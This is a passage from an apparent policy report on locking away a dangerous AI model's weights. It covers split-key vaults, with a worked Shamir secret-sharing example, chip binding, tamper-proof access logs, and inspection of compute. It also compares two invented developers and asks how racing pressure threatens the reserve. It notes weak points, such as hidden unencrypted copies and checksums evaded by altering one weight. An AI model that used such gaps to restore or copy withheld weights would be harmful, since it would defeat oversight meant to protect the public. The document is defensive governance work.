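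A model that can break into well-protected networks would interest intelligence services, so SL3 is too low for it. A developer whose threat model includes the most capable states can't yet claim to meet the first condition. It should either delete the weights or state openly that it accepts the risk.

### Splitting the key

Encryption makes the weights unreadable without a key, typically a 256-bit number, which the developer then has to protect. Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography, lets the developer split the key among, for instance, five holders so that any three can recover it and any two together learn nothing about it. This is safer than cutting the key into five pieces, because each piece would reveal part of the number and losing one would lose the whole key.

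The method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. A program hides the key as the point where a parabola crosses the vertical axis and gives each holder a different point on the curve. Suppose the key is 42. To keep the numbers small, the program keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101. It picks two random numbers, here 7 and 3, and calculates

f(x) = 42 + 7x + 3x² (remainder after division by 101)

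| Holder (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share f(x) | 52 | 68 | 90 | 17 | 51 |

If holders 1, 2 and 3 meet, the formula for a parabola through three points gives them

3 × 52 − 3 × 68 + 90 = 42

If holders 2, 3 and 4 meet instead, the multipliers are different:

6 × 68 − 8 × 90 + 3 × 17 = −261

Adding 101 three times again gives 42. Holders 1 and 2 together can work out only that the key is the third holder's share minus 48. Since that share could be any number from 0 to 100, so could the key, and no amount of computing power would help them. A real system replaces 101 with a prime number larger than any possible key.

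Choosing the number of holders means balancing the risk of theft against the risk of loss. Suppose that each year every holder has a 5% chance of giving up their share to a thief and a 5% chance of losing it, and that these events are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance that thieves get enough shares | Chance that too few shares remain |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 5% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
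| Any three of five | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All five of five | 1 in 3 million | 23% |

The holders are not independent if they all work for the same company, because the chief executive could order them all to hand over their shares. The company should therefore hold at most two of the five. The others could go to a regulator, a safety institute and a court, for example. The company then needs at least one outsider to open the vault, and the three outsiders can't open it without the company, because they don't have the encrypted file.

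Thiergart and colleagues would accept either a split key or a software approval procedure. The split key is safer for a reserve because an administrator may be able to override the software. RAND warns about such bypasses, including commands that force a change through without the second person's approval.

Splitting the key has two weaknesses. When three holders combine their shares, someone could copy the whole key, so they should combine them inside a tamper-resistant device. Afterwards they should encrypt the weights with a new key and destroy the old shares, along with any files that the old key opens. Splitting the key also doesn't protect against the use of unencrypted copies made before the vault existed, so a developer should encrypt the weights and search for other copies on the day it shelves the model.

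### Separating the weights from the chips

The developer can keep the encrypted disks in a building without AI chips, so that an engineer can't restart the model just by typing a command. Staff would have to fetch the disks first, which takes perhaps a day but leaves records at two sites.

Distance does little to stop a thief, because running one copy of a model takes few chips. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion weights needs at least 25 of them at two bytes per weight, but only 7 at four bits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 and have enough memory for the four-bit version, so the limit would prevent a thief from running thousands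 of copies but not from running one.

A developer could also tie the weights to particular chips. RAND recommends hardware that generates a key inside the chip and never releases it, so that only approved software on that chip can read the weights. The developer could then put the model out of reach by locking the chips away. Thiergart and colleagues find that current chips fall short of this, because Nvidia's Blackwell generation still relies partly on the server's main processor for protection, and chip makers don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. If the only copy of the key is inside the chips, a hardware failure could also destroy the reserve.

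The log needs protection too, because anyone who opens the store improperly has a reason to edit the log. At SL4, RAND would send the entries over a one-way link to a separate machine, where nobody can change them. An auditor can compare them with door records and the keyholders' own notes. RAND also mentions planting a fake copy of the weights that no one has a reason to touch, so that any access sets off an alarm. Many experts doubt that such traps work.

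### What outsiders can check

An outside inspector can count the chips a company has declared and has a good chance of noticing a large training run. Scher and colleagues propose that governments find existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, surprise inspections and informants. They draw on earlier verification studies by Scher and Thiergart (2024) and Baker and colleagues (2025). At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips to tell whether a company was training a model or only running one.

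The draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those above 10²² FLOP. These thresholds would cover some ways of restoring a shelved model but not others. The table applies the limits to the examples in earlier sections, counting only the new training.

| Route | New training | Status under the draft's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Load the stored weights | None | Resembles permitted use of an existing model |
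| Train a removed ability back in | 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP | No approval needed |
| Train a surviving base model on saved outputs | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Train a new base model | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Prohibited, at 500 times the limit |

The quickest routes are the hardest to detect. Nobody could retrain the base model in secret on 16 H100s, since it would take about 2,500 years. But a company that loads stored weights onto declared chips appears to be doing what the agreement allows, unless inspectors know which model is running. They could compare its checksum with that of the shelved model, but changing a single weight produces a different checksum. A capability test on the running model is more reliable. Regulators could address relearning by setting a lower compute limit for any training that starts from a dangerous model.

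No inspection can prove that a hidden copy doesn't exist. Two terabytes fit on one disk, and a disk in a drawer uses no electricity and does no calculations. Watching a company destroy its disks proves only that those disks are gone. Searches can still reduce the probability. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has kept a secret copy, and that a search would find it half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

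(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 5.3%

A second search lowers it to 2.7%, but only if it looks in places that the first one missed.

Employees may know more about hidden copies than any inspector could discover. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends legal protection for people who report dangers, and a representative to speak for them so they can stay anonymous. These proposals are for a government-run AI project, but a keyholder or storage technician at a private company would need the same protection.

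Inspectors also depend on the terms of their access. In a pilot review published in October 2026, METR and Redwood Research studied OpenAI's internal code and documents, but OpenAI could redact what they published, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### Approving a restart and letting the reserve lapse

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hastings-Woodhouse would require one before each new stage of development and have a board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, decide whether to proceed. For a model held in reserve, the board should decide before the keyholders combine their shares. It should approve a particular use, such as a month of searching for software flaws on an isolated network, and the keyholders should lock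 the model away again afterwards.

This conflicts with one reason for having a reserve, which is to respond quickly in an emergency. The developer can reduce the conflict by writing most of the safety case in advance, for the few uses it can foresee. Reviewers would then only have to check what has changed. If nobody can write a convincing case even with plenty of time, the model is unlikely to be useful in an emergency, which is a reason to delete it.

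A split key can also be used to end the arrangement. On the review date, all five holders destroy their shares unless the board has renewed the term. Every encrypted copy then becomes permanently unreadable, including any that nobody has found. This fails only if at least three holders secretly keep their shares. The smallpox stocks had the opposite default, so governments could keep them by postponing the decision.

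The review date should depend on how long the rebuild estimate stays valid. If the estimate is valid for only a few months, an annual review is too late.

### Two invented developers

Alder and Birch are two invented companies that have each shelved a model able to break into well-protected networks. Both still have the recipe, the staff and the 200,000 chips of the retraining example, so either could train the model again in 150 days. The government needs 30 days to detect a rebuild, 45 to decide and 15 to act. It also wants a margin in case detection takes twice as long as expected, so it requires 120 days in total.

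Alder has kept its weights in a vault. It holds two of the five shares, and the outside holders must wait 90 days after a request before they release theirs. Birch has erased its weights, and auditors have traced every copy. Under the earlier rule, Birch no longer keeps the capability, but the checklist is still useful for comparing the two.

| Condition | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Resists theft | Tested against criminals, but not against states | No weights to steal, but hundreds of staff know parts of the recipe |
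| No one person can restore | Yes, for the vault | No, the chief executive can order a new training run |
| Away from running machines | Yes, for the vault | No, staff use the recipe for other models |
| Logged access | Yes, but two older copies are missing | No, staff open the files every day |
| Enough time to respond | No, if a missing copy exists | Yes, for 66 days |
| Safety case first | Yes, the outside holders require it | Only as company policy |
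| Lapses at a review date | Yes, the holders destroy their shares | No date |

Alder fails because it can't account for two copies of the model. Its records list 14 copies from the months when staff used the model. One is in the vault, and the company can prove that it erased 11. If someone at Alder has one of the missing copies, the company could restart the model in about a day without asking any keyholder. Deleting the copy in the vault would not solve this. Until Alder finds the missing copies or proves that it erased them, the government should assume a rebuild time of one day and have inspectors check which models Alder's chips are running.

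If Alder clears up the matter, the vault's 90-day wait gives outsiders enough time, because a request for the shares alerts them on the first day and they need only 60 days to decide and act. Alder would then have the same time limit as Birch, because it could ignore the vault and train the model again. Alder would also have to show that the vault is secure against a state.

Birch does badly against the conditions, mainly because a company can't lock up a recipe as it can a file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge. A thief may need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen. The report's main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people know all of it, but protecting it against the most capable states could require isolated buildings and restrictions on employees'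 travel. But most of Birch's failures matter less than they would for Alder, because anyone who restores the model from the recipe still needs months and a very large number of chips.

Birch therefore passes for now, but not for long. If its chips and training methods improve at the rates assumed earlier, its rebuild time falls to 120 days after

67 + 83 ÷ 12^y = 120, so y = 0.18 years

or about 66 days. With no new chips, it would take about five months. A review after two months is therefore essential.

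Birch could extend this period by letting inspectors seal the environments it used to train the model to attack networks. Birch doesn't need them for its other products, and repairing them is one of the first steps in a rebuild. If an inspector checks the seals every week, detection takes at most seven days and the requirement falls to 7 + 7 + 45 + 15 = 74 days. A year after the shelving, the base model would be ready before the repairs were finished, so the rebuild would take 30 days for the repairs, 40 for post-training and 7 for the test, or 77 in total. Birch would still pass, by only three days. It would fail as soon as AI agents made post-training much faster, or if staff could reproduce the environments elsewhere without breaking the seals.

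Alder could use the same seals, so the choice between the two arrangements depends on what happens when a safeguard fails. A failure at Alder could give someone a working model within a day, whereas a failure at Birch would still leave outsiders some weeks to notice and react. Birch's arrangement is therefore the better default, and a developer should copy Alder's only if it has a specific use for the original weights.

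### Whether a reserve can survive competition

Someone might object that no reserve is safe as long as the developer has competitors. The conditions are easy to keep while the developer is ahead, but once a rival catches up, managers will press the reviewers to approve the model's return and the keyholders to hurry. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The developer would then be under the most pressure just when giving in could do the most harm. Companies have also changed their own rules before, as Anthropic did when it dropped its duty to delete weights it could not protect.

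This objection is convincing against a reserve that rests on the developer's promises. If Alder held three of the five shares, its managers could open the vault whenever they liked, and the log would only record that they had done so. With only two shares, they can't open it alone. The outside holders could still be pressured, so they need legal protection and funding that doesn't come from the company.

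Deleting the weights doesn't remove the pressure either, because a company in Birch's position would respond to a rival by training the model again. The objection therefore applies to leaving the recipe and the chips unsupervised as much as to keeping the weights. Barnett and Scher list racing between companies among the drawbacks of light regulation, and want governments to build the means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere before a halt is needed. A halt that also binds a company's rivals removes much of its reason to take its own weights out of storage.

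The objection remains strong when a government wants the model. If it can give orders to both the company and the national regulator, it controls three of Alder's five shares. Limiting the company and all other holders in its country to a total of two shares would prevent this. But few governments would agree to let foreigners decide whether they may use a powerful model developed in their own country.
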